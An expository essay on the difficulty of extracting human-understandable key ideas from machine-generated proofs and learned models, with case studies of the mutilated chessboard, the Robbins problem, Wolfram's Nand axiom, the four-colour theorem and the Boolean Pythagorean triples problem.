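# Extracting the Key Ideas from Machine-Generated Proofs and Large Learned Models

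## What it means to extract the ideas of a proof or a model

Computers now produce proofs that run to millions of lines, and learned models whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. These proofs can be correct and these models useful even when nobody understands them. Extracting the key ideas of a proof or model means finding the few statements or concepts on which most of the proof or the model's behaviour depends, putting them in a form a person can hold in mind, and using them to explain why the theorem holds or how the model reaches its outputs.

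In his 2015 Quanta Magazine column, *The Rise of Computer-Aided Explanation*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen treated proofs and models as two cases of one problem. His main example of a model was statistical translation. In the late 1980s, a team at IBM dropped the grammar rules that earlier translation programs relied on and had a computer compare the English and French transcripts of the Canadian parliament. The computer estimated how likely each English word was to appear opposite a given French one, and how words tend to change places, and it translated new sentences from those estimates alone. It did much better than the systems that linguists had designed. As an example of a proof, Nielsen pointed to Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which used a computation too long for a person to check.

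Nielsen called both of these explanations. A proof shows that a result is true and also explains why, so a computer's proof is arguably a computer's explanation. He called the translation model's weaker explanation circumstantial, because the model translates *bonjour* as *hello* only on the grounds that this has nearly always been the translation before. He also quoted two people who would not call these explanations. The linguist Noam Chomsky complained that statistical models of language succeed only by approximating unanalysed data, and compared them to a model that predicts the next movements of a swarm of bees without explaining why bees dance. The mathematician Pierre Deligne said, "I believe in a proof if I understand it, if it's clear." Chomsky doubted that the model had captured the structure of language at all, whereas Deligne's objection would apply even if the computer's proof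 were correct beyond doubt, because he wanted to understand it himself.

Nielsen kept the computer's results and treated the complaints as a research programme. He asked whether someone could recover verbs and nouns from a statistical model of language, or find units of language that linguists had never noticed. As far as he knew, nobody had. The nearest success he could cite was Hod Lipson's algorithms, which infer force laws and conserved quantities from raw measurements of a mechanical system, but Lipson had so far analysed only simple systems. Nielsen concluded that there were "few powerful techniques" for taking a computer-assisted proof or model, extracting its most important ideas and answering conceptual questions about it.

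Here, a *key idea* is a short statement, concept or construction from which an expert could rebuild most of a long argument or predict most of a model's behaviour. A *conceptual question* asks why something holds, what it depends on or what would change it, rather than whether it is correct. One can ask where a proof uses a particular hypothesis. If it never does, the theorem holds without that hypothesis and covers more than its author thought. One can also ask what a network computes on the way to an answer, for instance whether it retrieves one stored fact or combines two.

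### Formal proofs and neural networks

A formal proof is a proof in a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Asterisk's *Automating Math* compares the check to clicking a button, but notes that the software confirms a proof someone already has and does not find one. Most recent formal proofs use a language named Lean, whose main library of mathematics is Mathlib. A small program within Lean, the kernel, decides whether each step is valid. If the kernel is sound, a false theorem will not get through, however unreliable the software or person that wrote the proof. Kernels occasionally have faults. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, a position paper on machine-scale mathematics, Yu and Jia (2025) recall a bug in the kernel of another system, Coq, that briefly let false theorems pass.

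A lemma is an intermediate result that a mathematician proves once and then uses in a larger proof. Lemmas let mathematicians divide the work. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes mathematicians who break a problem into small chunks, solve them one at a time and reassemble them, while the checker guarantees that every piece is correct. A dependency graph records which statements in a proof depend on which others.

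Writing a proof so that a computer can check it makes it longer. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, takes a few hundred printed pages. According to Yu and Jia, its formal version takes about half a million lines of code, which expand to hundreds of millions of elementary inferences when the proof checker's kernel checks them. They assume a human reader could check a thousand inferences an hour, and at that pace every hundred million would take about fifty working years.

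A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, so they change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "this sentence is in French". A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one computation.

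Proofs and networks are hard to read for somewhat different reasons. Every line of a formal proof has a definite meaning, but there are too many lines. A single weight or activation in a network usually means nothing on its own, so anyone studying the network has to find the units of meaning before asking how they fit together. The two problems are more similar than they look, though, because a proof can also lack the concept a reader needs.

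### The chessboard with two missing corners

If two diagonally opposite corner squares are cut off an 8-by-8 chessboard, 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares that remain. The philosopher Max Black posed this as a puzzle in 1946.

One way to prove this is to try every possible placement. Either a horizontal or a vertical domino must cover the square beside a missing corner. If the search tries the horizontal one first, the next square presents a similar choice, and so on, until some square has no free neighbour left. The search then returns to its latest choice and tries the alternative. Once every branch has reached a dead end, the list of dead ends is a valid proof, but it is extremely long and explains each failure separately, by identifying the particular square that was stranded.

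The other way is to look at the colours. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. The two opposite corners removed from the board have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no tiling exists.

McCarthy (1964) proposed the puzzle as a challenge for automated reasoning in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*. He observed that it is easy to state in formal logic but that the usual counting argument does not translate readily, and he conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for programs. The standard modern approach uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no constraints can all be satisfied. Each possible domino position gets one yes-or-no variable (108 on the 8-by-8 board), and the constraints require that exactly one domino cover each square. This description contains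 no information about colour, as Heule, Kiesl and Biere point out in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, so a program would have to introduce colour itself to find the short argument.

Many SAT solvers rely on a single rule of inference, resolution, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". Each of these lists of alternatives is called a clause, and a solver shows that the constraints conflict by deriving clauses until it reaches one with no alternatives left. In 2001, Dantchev and Riis settled McCarthy's conjecture for resolution in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution*. They proved that every resolution proof for a 2n-by-2n board with two opposite corners missing has size 2^Ω(n), meaning that for some fixed c > 0 and all large n, it takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

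The argument treats a proof as a game. An Adversary falsely claims to have a tiling. A Prover asks him about one possible domino at a time, may forget earlier answers to save memory, and wins when she catches a contradiction. A short resolution proof would give her a winning strategy that needs only a short list of positions. But the Adversary can answer so that the contradiction could still be anywhere within some region, and each question shrinks this region by at most a constant factor. At some point, therefore, the region covers a sizeable fraction of the board without filling it, and its border has length proportional to n. To confine the contradiction to that region, the Prover must remember a number of answers that is also proportional to n. The Adversary fixes many of his answers at random beforehand, so any one such position matches them with a probability exponentially small in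 n, and the Prover needs exponentially many positions on her list to win every time.

Experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Heule and his co-authors report that the SAT Competition of 2018 included boards of up to 20 by 20, and that no solver finished the two largest within 5,000 seconds. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) used the solver Kissat to produce a proof of over 65 million clauses for the 20-by-20 board. The colour argument for that board is as short as for the small one.

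Deleting the unneeded steps of a long proof may not reveal its idea, and the chessboard is a case where it cannot. If the remaining steps still form a proof, they form a resolution proof, and every resolution proof of the chessboard result is exponentially long. The idea depends on colour, a concept that someone has to add because the clauses concern only the positions of dominoes.

Bryant and colleagues show how much it helps to let the proof introduce new variables that count. Their method sweeps the board column by column and adds up the weights of the horizontal dominoes that cross from each column into the next. A domino has weight 1 if the row and column numbers of its left-hand square have an even sum, and weight 2 if the sum is odd. Modulo 3, the total is 2 after the first column, every later column preserves it, and the last column then produces a contradiction. Whether the sum is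 even or odd gives the square's colour, and 2 is the same as −1 modulo 3, so the counter keeps a running tally of one colour against the other. Proofs of this kind stay below a million clauses up to n = 140 (n is here the full width of the board), whereas the earlier methods had all passed a million by n = 50. Proving the sweep across one strip of columns as a lemma, and reusing it for the remaining strips, raises this limit to n = 318. The idea came from the people who designed the counters, not from the solver.

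Reading a machine's proof can still suggest an idea to a person, as happened with the same puzzle. Heule and colleagues were studying proofs from a modified solver that works in a stronger system than resolution, which lets it discard an arrangement if a similar one would serve as well. They noticed some unusually short clauses that encoded a swap. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, fill the same 2-by-2 block as two vertical ones side by side, so a search may ignore the horizontal pair. With this pattern and one other ruled out, an ordinary solver easily solved the puzzle on a 50-by-50 board. The argument does not use colour. Heule and his co-authors concluded that programs should look for short arguments of their own instead of imitating human ones. That may well be the best way to get short proofs. But the swap explains the puzzle less well than colour does, because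 it is equally valid on boards that dominoes can cover, and only the search that follows establishes the impossibility.

### Four tests of an extraction

The comparison between colour and the swap relied on four standards. A successful extraction is much *shorter* than the original. It is *faithful*, meaning it describes what the proof or network does and is not just a plausible story. It lets us *predict* what happens when something changes, and we can *reuse* it elsewhere.

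The colouring idea does well on length and prediction. A board missing two squares of the same colour can never be tiled, while the mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that a board missing one square of each colour always can. The idea also answers the conceptual question of where the argument uses the hypothesis that the missing corners are opposite. It uses only the fact that those corners have the same colour. The prediction can fail when more squares are removed. If a corner is left intact but both its neighbours are removed, along with two squares of the corner's own colour from elsewhere, the colours balance but no domino can cover the corner. The same colouring can be reused to show that a piece moving one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, cannot start in one corner of a full board, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner. Each of its 63 moves would take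 it to a square of the other colour, so it would finish on a different colour from the one it started on, whereas opposite corners have the same colour.

Faithfulness is awkward to apply because an explanation of a network must describe that network, while an explanation of a theorem can replace the original proof. The colour argument is not faithful to Kissat's proof, with its 65 million clauses; it is a different proof of the same theorem. That doesn't matter for explaining why no tiling exists, because anyone can check the colour argument independently. For a network, a simple procedure that reproduces its answers on every input tried may still differ from what the network computes, and the two may disagree on the next input.

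Some writers doubt that machine proofs will in general have anything short to extract. Yu and Jia argue that human proofs, even enormous ones, usually come with a hierarchy of lemmas that mathematicians can summarise, while automated pipelines often produce proofs with little discernible structure. Each low-level step may be indispensable, so that pruning breaks the verification. They add that, by known results in logic, some true statements have no substantially shorter proof within a given system, and they find it plausible that AI provers are producing such proofs. But a theorem with no short proof in one system may have one in another. Resolution proofs of the chessboard theorem are incompressible in this sense, yet the theorem has a proof of a few sentences once the proof can refer to colour. Incompressibility in one language is therefore poor evidence that no key idea exists, though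 it is good evidence that trimming will not find it. Yu and Jia also suggest folding the deeper parts of a proof out of sight and showing readers only as much as they can manage. This has the same limitation, because folding a resolution proof of the chessboard theorem would hide some of the clauses about dominoes without introducing the idea of colour.

They are more convincing about measurement. Their proposal requires every proof to have a version that takes little enough effort for its reader and is close enough in meaning to the original, which is roughly the demand for shortness and faithfulness together. Effort is easy to measure. They concede that there is no agreed measure for loss of meaning, and that the acceptable loss varies between disciplines and even between individuals. Prediction and reuse are useful partly because they can expose a bad summary without anyone having to measure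 how much meaning it lost.

### Generating, verifying and digesting

Even a good extraction has to reach people who can use it, and the mathematician Terence Tao has argued that the delays now occur at this stage. His essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which grew out of his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, separates several jobs that mathematicians used to do more or less together. *Generating* a proof means producing it, and *verifying* it means establishing that it is correct. *Digesting* it is Tao's term for most of what comes afterwards: someone writes a clear exposition, referees and other experts absorb the result into their own work, and eventually textbooks present it in its natural generality, with what he calls its right proof in place of its first one.

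AI tools have considerably sped up the first two jobs. In one controlled trial that Tao cites, four AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems from mathematicians, and referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. Lean and similar languages, together with programs that translate ordinary mathematics into them, have made verification much faster. Digestion has not kept up, and Tao gives several reasons. Machine-written mathematics tends to spend too long on trivial steps and to rush or even obscure the novel part of the argument. It often fails to connect the result to earlier work. It can also be too smooth. In a human proof, an apology, a fussy lemma or a change of notation shows the reader where the author struggled, and a text without these traces is easy to read but hard to learn from. Human authors can describe their false starts, but it is hard to see how an AI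 tool reached its solution, especially when a company keeps the workings secret. Refereeing and exposition also depend on volunteers, who get less credit than those who are first to prove a result.

The faults of exposition belong to current tools, and Tao expects considerable improvement if AI progresses as his essay assumes. But expert attention would remain scarce even if every machine-written proof were clear, because a community has to decide what it values, and that takes people time. His evidence for the backlog is observational. A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for the argument. In several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to do so. Tao warns of "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up at each stage faster than the next stage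 can process them. He also thinks mathematicians may soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain.

Tao proposes, as a rule of thumb, that researchers should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof that no human can properly explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This turns Deligne's complaint into a standard for journals. The rule assumes that an explanation exists, but Yu and Jia allow that some proofs may have no version that is both faithful and understandable to humans. Under Tao's rule, those results would remain incomplete permanently.

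## Short machine proofs in algebra: the Robbins problem and Wolfram's axiom

Even short machine proofs can be hard to understand. In 1996 a computer program settled the Robbins problem, which had been open for more than sixty years, with a proof of 17 steps. Another program's proof, found in 2000 for Wolfram's axiom, takes 307 steps. Both concern Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". A patient reader can check either proof line by line, but doing so gave readers little idea of why the results were true. People later rewrote the first proof in terms they could partly follow, but nobody has managed this for the second.

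### The Robbins problem

In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. They use an operation +, which one can read as "or", and an operation n, which one can read as "not". Two of the equations state that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace it:

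n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Every Boolean algebra satisfies the Robbins equation. The open question was whether every algebra that satisfies the equation and the two rules about sums is Boolean. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), mathematicians had little intuition about the problem partly because the only known example of a Robbins algebra was also Boolean.

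The problem would have been easy with one extra law, n(n(x)) = x, which makes two negations cancel. Substituting n(x) for x in the Robbins equation, applying n to both sides, and cancelling the double negations gives Huntington's equation. But nobody could derive the cancellation law from the Robbins equation.

In 1979 Steve Winker began to look for weaker properties that would also make a Robbins algebra Boolean. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts that theorem provers at Argonne National Laboratory easily showed that several candidates were enough, such as the existence of a zero or the law x + x = x. Winker then proved by hand, with insight from the programs' searches, that the algebra need only contain one pair of elements C and D with C + D = C, or even one pair with n(C + D) = n(C). Under the first condition, D behaves like a zero when added to C, though perhaps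 not when added to other elements.

William McCune's program EQP tried to prove that some C and D satisfy n(C + D) = n(C). It started from the assumption that no such pair exists and derived new equations until it reached a contradiction. Its main rule was paramodulation, which generalises ordinary rewriting. The program fills in the variables of two equations so that one side of the first matches part of the second, then replaces that part with the first equation's other side.

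The Robbins equation can be combined with itself in this way. Put n(x + n(y)) in place of x, and x + y in place of y. The left-hand side now contains n(n(x + n(y)) + n(x + y)), which by the original equation equals x. Replacing it gives

n(n(n(x + n(y)) + x + y) + x) = n(x + n(y)).

The new equation is true, but nothing about it suggests that it is worth keeping. EQP combined equations this way for about eight days, discarding any that exceeded a size limit, and found its proof on October 10, 1996. Its matching procedure ignored the order and grouping of terms in sums, so EQP spent no steps rearranging them. A related program, Otter, then produced a more detailed version of the proof that a simple checking program could verify.

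*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that EQP proved only that a suitable pair exists, not the original statement. Getting from there to Boolean algebra required a human lemma. That lemma is the most intelligible stage of the argument, and it was proved more than a decade before EQP's result.

The machine's part was much harder to understand. According to *Fail better* (2015), the substitutions involved long terms that were hard to parse, and the first computer proofs seemed too unstructured to give readers much insight. Shortening the proof helped only partly. McCune later reduced the 17 steps to eight, and the web page for McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem* lists a proof that reaches C + D = C without the other condition. The same search also produced a direct derivation of Huntington's equation, which is logically tidier but skips the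 one intermediate goal that a person had a reason to pursue.

### Rewriting the Robbins proof for people

Bernd Dahn reworked EQP's proof by hand in 1998 to make it more readable. Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, drew on Dahn's version and on McCune's and Huntington's results for a formal proof in another system, so at least one other person could use the revision. According to the *Robbins equation* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, every proof known in 2000 was based on EQP's. The rewriters had reorganised the machine's argument but had not replaced it in the way that the colouring argument replaces a search through domino placements.

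The mathematician Louis Kauffman changed the notation. As Kauffman explains in *Box Algebra, Boundary Mathematics, Logic and Laws of Form*, a box around an expression means "not", and two expressions side by side mean "or". With square brackets for boxes, the Robbins equation becomes

[[xy][x[y]]] = x.

Only the nesting of the boxes matters, so a reader can move them around within the same space without separate steps for the rules about order and grouping. Kauffman (2001) claims in *The Robbins problem* that this change of language lets people fill in and understand a proof that had been accessible only to computers.

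The notation saves a reader the same bookkeeping that EQP's matching procedure saved the program. The gain also depends on writing in two dimensions. When naipmoro wrote a formal derivation using parentheses on a line, properties that are obvious with boxes had to be proved case by case as auxiliary theorems. Even with boxes, a reader may follow each substitution without seeing why anyone would choose it.

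A 2003 write-up by A. Mann does more to explain the choice. Wampler-Doty (2026), in *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*, formalises it. The argument uses the shorthand 2x for x + x and 3x for x + x + x, and its central identity is

2x + n(n(3x) + x) = 2x.

This is Winker's condition C + D = C, with C = 2x and D = n(n(3x) + x). The seemingly arbitrary expression for D equals zero in a Boolean algebra, where 3x is just x and D is therefore "not (not-x or x)". The proof has thus constructed an expression that will turn out to be zero, and has shown that it already acts as zero when added to one element, C. From this, the proof constructs an element that equals its own double, uses that element to define a zero that works for every element, and derives the cancellation of double negation. Huntington's equation then follows by the short substitution given earlier.

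That summary is close to a key idea. An expert who had it would know the purpose of the machine's part of the proof and could probably rebuild much of what comes after. The derivation of the central identity would be harder to rebuild, because it rests on a series of about ten further identities, one of which has four variables and negations nested six deep. Wampler-Doty's names for the special elements, "secret object" and "fake bot" (for the new zero), do not suggest a natural meaning.

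Some specialists are more optimistic about proofs of this kind. *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* argues that proofs from axioms are more likely than other types to provide new insights. *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (Arthan and Oliva, 2019) gives this view some support. Arthan and Oliva used Prover9, a successor to the Robbins programs, to study hoops, which are algebras with an addition and a kind of subtraction. They extracted new abstractions and conjectures from the program's proofs and used these to guide further searches. A good abbreviation can help a lot. For example, once the compound "x plus (y minus x)" has its own symbol, Prover9 can show that it obeys the laws of a least upper bound, and every hoop then has a familiar ordering. Arthan and Oliva concede that a readable proof is not always easy to extract.

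### Wolfram's axiom

Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), describes a case in which similar efforts have failed. On January 29, 2000, he found that a single equation is enough for the whole of Boolean algebra:

((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c.

The dot can stand for Nand, which means "not both". Wolfram found the axiom by listing simple candidates and testing them with an automated theorem prover, and he also showed that no simpler axiom works. The proof derives a set of axioms for Boolean algebra that Henry Sheffer published in 1913. It has 307 steps and fills about 30 pages, and its intermediate equations contain up to 60 symbols. By 2018, when Wolfram published *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, anyone with his company's software could generate the proof in under a minute. He still could not explain it, and he writes in the 2025 essay that nobody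 else has made much progress.

The essay therefore experiments on the proof. It concentrates on the 104 steps that establish a · b = b · a, because they include much of the hard work.

He first drew a dependency graph of the lemmas, which showed roughly how the proof proceeds. Early steps mostly build large equations, and later ones mostly reduce them to small ones. He also looked for "pivotal" lemmas, from which the program derives many others directly. One was a · b = b · a itself. The others were fairly simple, but he could not match them to anything in the mathematical literature.

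The graph also shows how little guidance a reader gets. The second round of one kind of combination produces 31,431 new equations, and the proof uses 13 of them, but nothing visible at that stage distinguishes those 13 from the rest. Replacing every lemma with its own derivation makes the proof harder to follow, because the 104 steps become 83,314 applications of the axiom. The lemmas avoid most of this repetition, but they don't explain the result.

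Wolfram then had the prover derive 1,341 small equations about Nand and counted how often lemmas recurred. The proofs used about 200,000 lemmas, but only about 1,200 were distinct, and 49 appeared in every proof. These 49 included very long equations and came at the beginning of the proofs, where the prover combines the axiom with itself. When he supplied all 49 as extra axioms, the proof of a · b = b · a fell to 51 lemmas but was no easier to understand.

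Appearing in many of these proofs is a poor sign of a lemma's importance, because the proofs all start from the same axiom and come from the same program, and whatever the program derives first is likely to recur everywhere. Supplying a lemma in advance and measuring how much shorter other proofs become is more informative. When Wolfram added a · b = b · a, one proof fell from 56 steps to 18, though some others did not get shorter. Adding a second lemma, which had appeared in all the proofs of 200 steps or more, cut the 18-step proof to nine. Wolfram still found those nine steps "remarkably hard to follow", so this test identifies what is useful to the prover, but not necessarily what a person would understand.

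Giving names to the most common subexpressions did not compress the proof much either. Wolfram also tried to work out what each lemma was "about" by finding which of the 16 possible operations on two values satisfy it. The axiom holds for two of them, Nand and Nor, while a · b = b · a holds for eight. He hoped that these sets would show the proof gradually narrowing its subject, but they had no obvious relation to one another.

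The prover might have missed a shorter proof. To test this, he listed all 5,062 equations reachable from the axiom in two ordinary substitutions and had the prover prove each one. It most often took four steps, and in one case 15. Its proofs can therefore be about twice as long as necessary, at least for easy results. The list grows too quickly with the number of substitutions to check the main theorem this way. Other strong provers gave similar proofs, usually a little longer.

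Language models did no better. One model, asked for a proof from scratch, assumed that the grouping of terms makes no difference, which is false for Nand. When models were given the finished proof and asked to explain it, they typically wrote a reasonable general introduction, then repeated the input when pressed for details. They sometimes discussed lemmas that were not in the proof when asked how its lemmas related to known mathematics, and none of the connections they suggested quite fit. These results come from models available in January 2025 and are only weak evidence about later ones.

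### Whether a summary exists

Wolfram suspects that there is no explanation to find. His reason is computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes there is no faster way to learn the outcome than to run them. His example is cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly change colour according to a simple rule. Some of his patterns die out after exactly 100 steps, and for most of these he can give no reason except that the rule produces that result. He thinks the theorem probably "just happens to be true" in the same sense. He adds that almost no possible theorems have short proofs, although he allows that an interesting theorem may be different.

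The Robbins case gives reason to doubt that failed searches show a proof to be irreducible. Counting the lemmas in EQP's proof would not have revealed that D represents zero. To see this, one has to interpret the expression in a Boolean algebra, and it helps to know from Winker why such an element would matter. Most of Wolfram's methods describe the proof's equations by their size, frequency or connections, so their failure is weak evidence about whether some concept from elsewhere would organise the proof. He recognises this, and compares the missing abstraction to complex numbers, which help to find the real solutions of cubic equations even though the imaginary parts cancel at the end. He has not proved that this theorem is irreducible, and even such a proof might apply to only one system of inference, as with the chessboard.

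However, the Robbins rewritings are not strong evidence that Wolfram's challenge has a solution. They started from a much shorter proof, Winker's conditions were already known, and the middle of the rewritten argument is still obscure.

It may also matter what counts as a solution. Wolfram wants an abstraction that covers many examples, and probably many axiom systems, because otherwise one could name the whole proof and call that an explanation. Winker's conditions would fail this test because they apply only to Robbins algebras, but they are the main reason anyone can say what EQP's proof accomplished. A similarly specific intermediate step for Wolfram's axiom would be useful even if it explained nothing else.

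## Proofs by exhaustive computation: four colours and Pythagorean triples

Readers of the Robbins proof could follow each step but had to work out what the steps were for. A proof by exhaustive computation divides a theorem into cases and settles each one, so the purpose of every step is obvious, but nobody can take in all the cases. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem consists of two well-understood ideas followed by a computation that nobody absorbs. The 2016 proof that solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem contains little besides computation and fills almost 200 terabytes.

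### The two ideas behind the four-colour proof

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a stretch of border get different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852. In their account of their proof, Appel and Haken trace its basic method to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published an incorrect proof in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, considered one with the fewest countries, and tried to show that it cannot exist.

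The first idea is an unavoidable set. This is a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, such that every map contains at least one of them. The second idea is that of a reducible configuration, one that cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, the theorem follows, because a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them, which contradicts reducibility.

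Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. (It is enough to consider maps in which no more than three countries meet at a point.) A country with three neighbours is reducible, because we can remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put it back in a colour its neighbours don't use. With four neighbours there may be no spare colour. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the country. If no chain of red and green countries connects the red neighbour to the green one, we can swap red and green in the red neighbour and every country connected to it by such a chain, which frees red for the removed country. If there is a connecting chain, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so we can swap blue and yellow in the same way, starting from the blue neighbour, without changing the yellow one, and this frees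 blue.

When a country had five neighbours, Kempe carried out two swaps at once. Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that this can fail. Mathematicians therefore had to replace the country with five neighbours with larger configurations, and Heinrich Heesch later developed a general method, called discharging, for finding unavoidable sets of them.

The discharging method gives a country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of countries, borders and meeting points, implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Moving charge between countries leaves the total unchanged, so some country must still have positive charge afterwards. In a history of the proof, Robin Wilson uses this to show that a map in which every country has at least five neighbours must contain a pentagon (a country with five neighbours) touching another pentagon or a hexagon.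 Suppose no pentagon touches either, and let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours. Pentagons and hexagons now have no charge. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and would need at least six neighbouring pentagons to become positive, but then two of those pentagons would touch. A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so its charge stays negative, as does the charge of any country with more neighbours. No country therefore has positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12.

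This new unavoidable set does not help prove the theorem, because colour swaps cannot prove two adjacent pentagons reducible (*A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory*, 2024). In 1913 George Birkhoff found a larger configuration that swaps can prove reducible, a diamond of four pentagons. There are essentially 31 ways to colour the ring of six countries around it. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and swaps turn each of the others into one that does.

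These two ideas are enough to know how to look for a proof, but they don't guarantee that an unavoidable finite set of reducible configurations exists.

### Finding the configurations

The work of checking a configuration grows quickly with the size of its ring. A ring of six countries has 31 colourings and a ring of 14 has 199,291. Wilson reports Appel and Haken's estimate that checking one of the harder configurations by hand would take about five years of 40-hour weeks. By their own count, their final proof used 487 discharging rules and 1,482 configurations, though later authors give 1,478 or 1,476 configurations. Appel and Haken examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and used 1,200 hours of computer time.

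Some of what guided the search is more illuminating than the list it produced. Heesch could look at a configuration and say, with at least 80 per cent accuracy, whether it was reducible. He also identified three apparent obstacles to reducibility, including a country that touches four consecutive countries of the ring. No one has found an exception or proved that none exists. Appel and Haken therefore looked for unavoidable sets without these obstacles before using much computer time to check reducibility. When a configuration took too long to check, they could usually replace it easily.

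Because configurations can be replaced, no individual one matters much. *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) compares the proof to a bridge over-engineered for safety, and Wilson describes it as effectively many thousands of proofs. A list of the most frequently used configurations would therefore be a poor summary of why four colours suffice. Heesch's obstacles are closer to a key idea, since they are short and can be used to predict which configurations will work. However, a reader can verify the finished proof without knowing about them.

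Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) started to read the original proof, soon gave up, and constructed their own along the same lines. Their paper, *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, shortened the list to 633 configurations and used 32 discharging rules. It also confirmed Heesch's conjecture that, when a country has positive charge after discharging, there is a reducible configuration among its neighbours and their neighbours. This result improves our understanding because it shows how far one has to look. It also avoids a major complication in the earlier proof, where large configurations could wrap around the map and meet themselves.

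The smaller numbers add less to our understanding of the proof than they seem to. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas gives a geometric account of the first few rules, which send the charge of each pentagon to nearby countries with at least seven neighbours. This natural scheme has some exceptions, so he and his co-authors found the remaining rules by trial and error, with "no particular plan or pattern". The unavoidability argument for the hardest cases still takes about 13,000 lines, and in 1998 Thomas described the theorem as "not yet fully understood". Toft and Jensen, in *Problem 2.1*, record that Georges Gonthier's 2008 article explained a version that general-purpose proof-checking software can verify. That version mainly answers doubts about correctness and does not remove the cases.

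Later proofs use longer lists. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) needs 2,822 configurations because it admits only those for which colour swaps suffice, and excludes a more complicated method that first replaces the configuration with a smaller one. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,200 to prove a considerably stronger result. Earlier proofs guarantee one place where a map can be simplified, while this one guarantees a number of separate places proportional to the size of the map, which leads to a much faster colouring algorithm. Its main insight is that such places also occur in large flat regions, where every country has zero charge after discharging. Readers need to look only at the argument and the programs that handle the configurations, not at the configurations.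 The number of configurations is a bad measure of how well people understand the theorem, since this list is 13 times longer than the one from 1996 and the proof contains a new idea.

The two ideas have also been useful elsewhere. Thomas calls discharging a standard tool in graph theory, and his student Tom Fowler extended the 1996 proof to determine which planar graphs have only one four-colouring, apart from renaming the colours. *Acyclic List Colouring Locally Planar Graphs* (2024) applies discharging to a different colouring problem but needs new tools for reducibility, because the existing ones do not apply to it. But nobody has used these ideas to prove that four colours suffice without the search, and Appel and Haken left open whether a short proof exists.

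### Colouring Pythagorean triples

Three positive whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could decide whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that no such colouring exists. The numbers from 1 to 7824 can be coloured this way, but adding 7825 makes it impossible.

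For a SAT solver, each number becomes a variable that is true for red and false for blue. Each triple gives two clauses, one requiring at least one red member and the other at least one blue. There are 9,472 triples up to 7825. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple can be removed, because one can colour the number last and choose a colour that gives the triple both colours. Removing such triples repeatedly leaves 7,336. Heule and his co-authors also fixed 2520, the number in the most triples, as red, since swapping the two colours in a valid colouring gives another valid colouring.

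They then split the problem into cubes, which are lists of assumptions such as "this number is red and those two are blue". To choose which numbers to split on, one program tried a colour, worked out what it forced (if two members of a triple are red, the third must be blue) and estimated how much it restricted the rest. The program produced a million cubes, each with 12 to 49 assumptions, that together cover every colouring. It then split each cube again, which made billions of smaller cases, and a second solver showed that all of them were impossible.

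The first version of the splitting method would have taken an estimated 300,000 hours of processor time. Manual tuning reduced this to about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 processor cores. The improvement came from knowing how to steer a solver, not from any new fact about Pythagorean triples. A mathematical idea can reduce computing time much more, as the counting variables later did for the chessboard.

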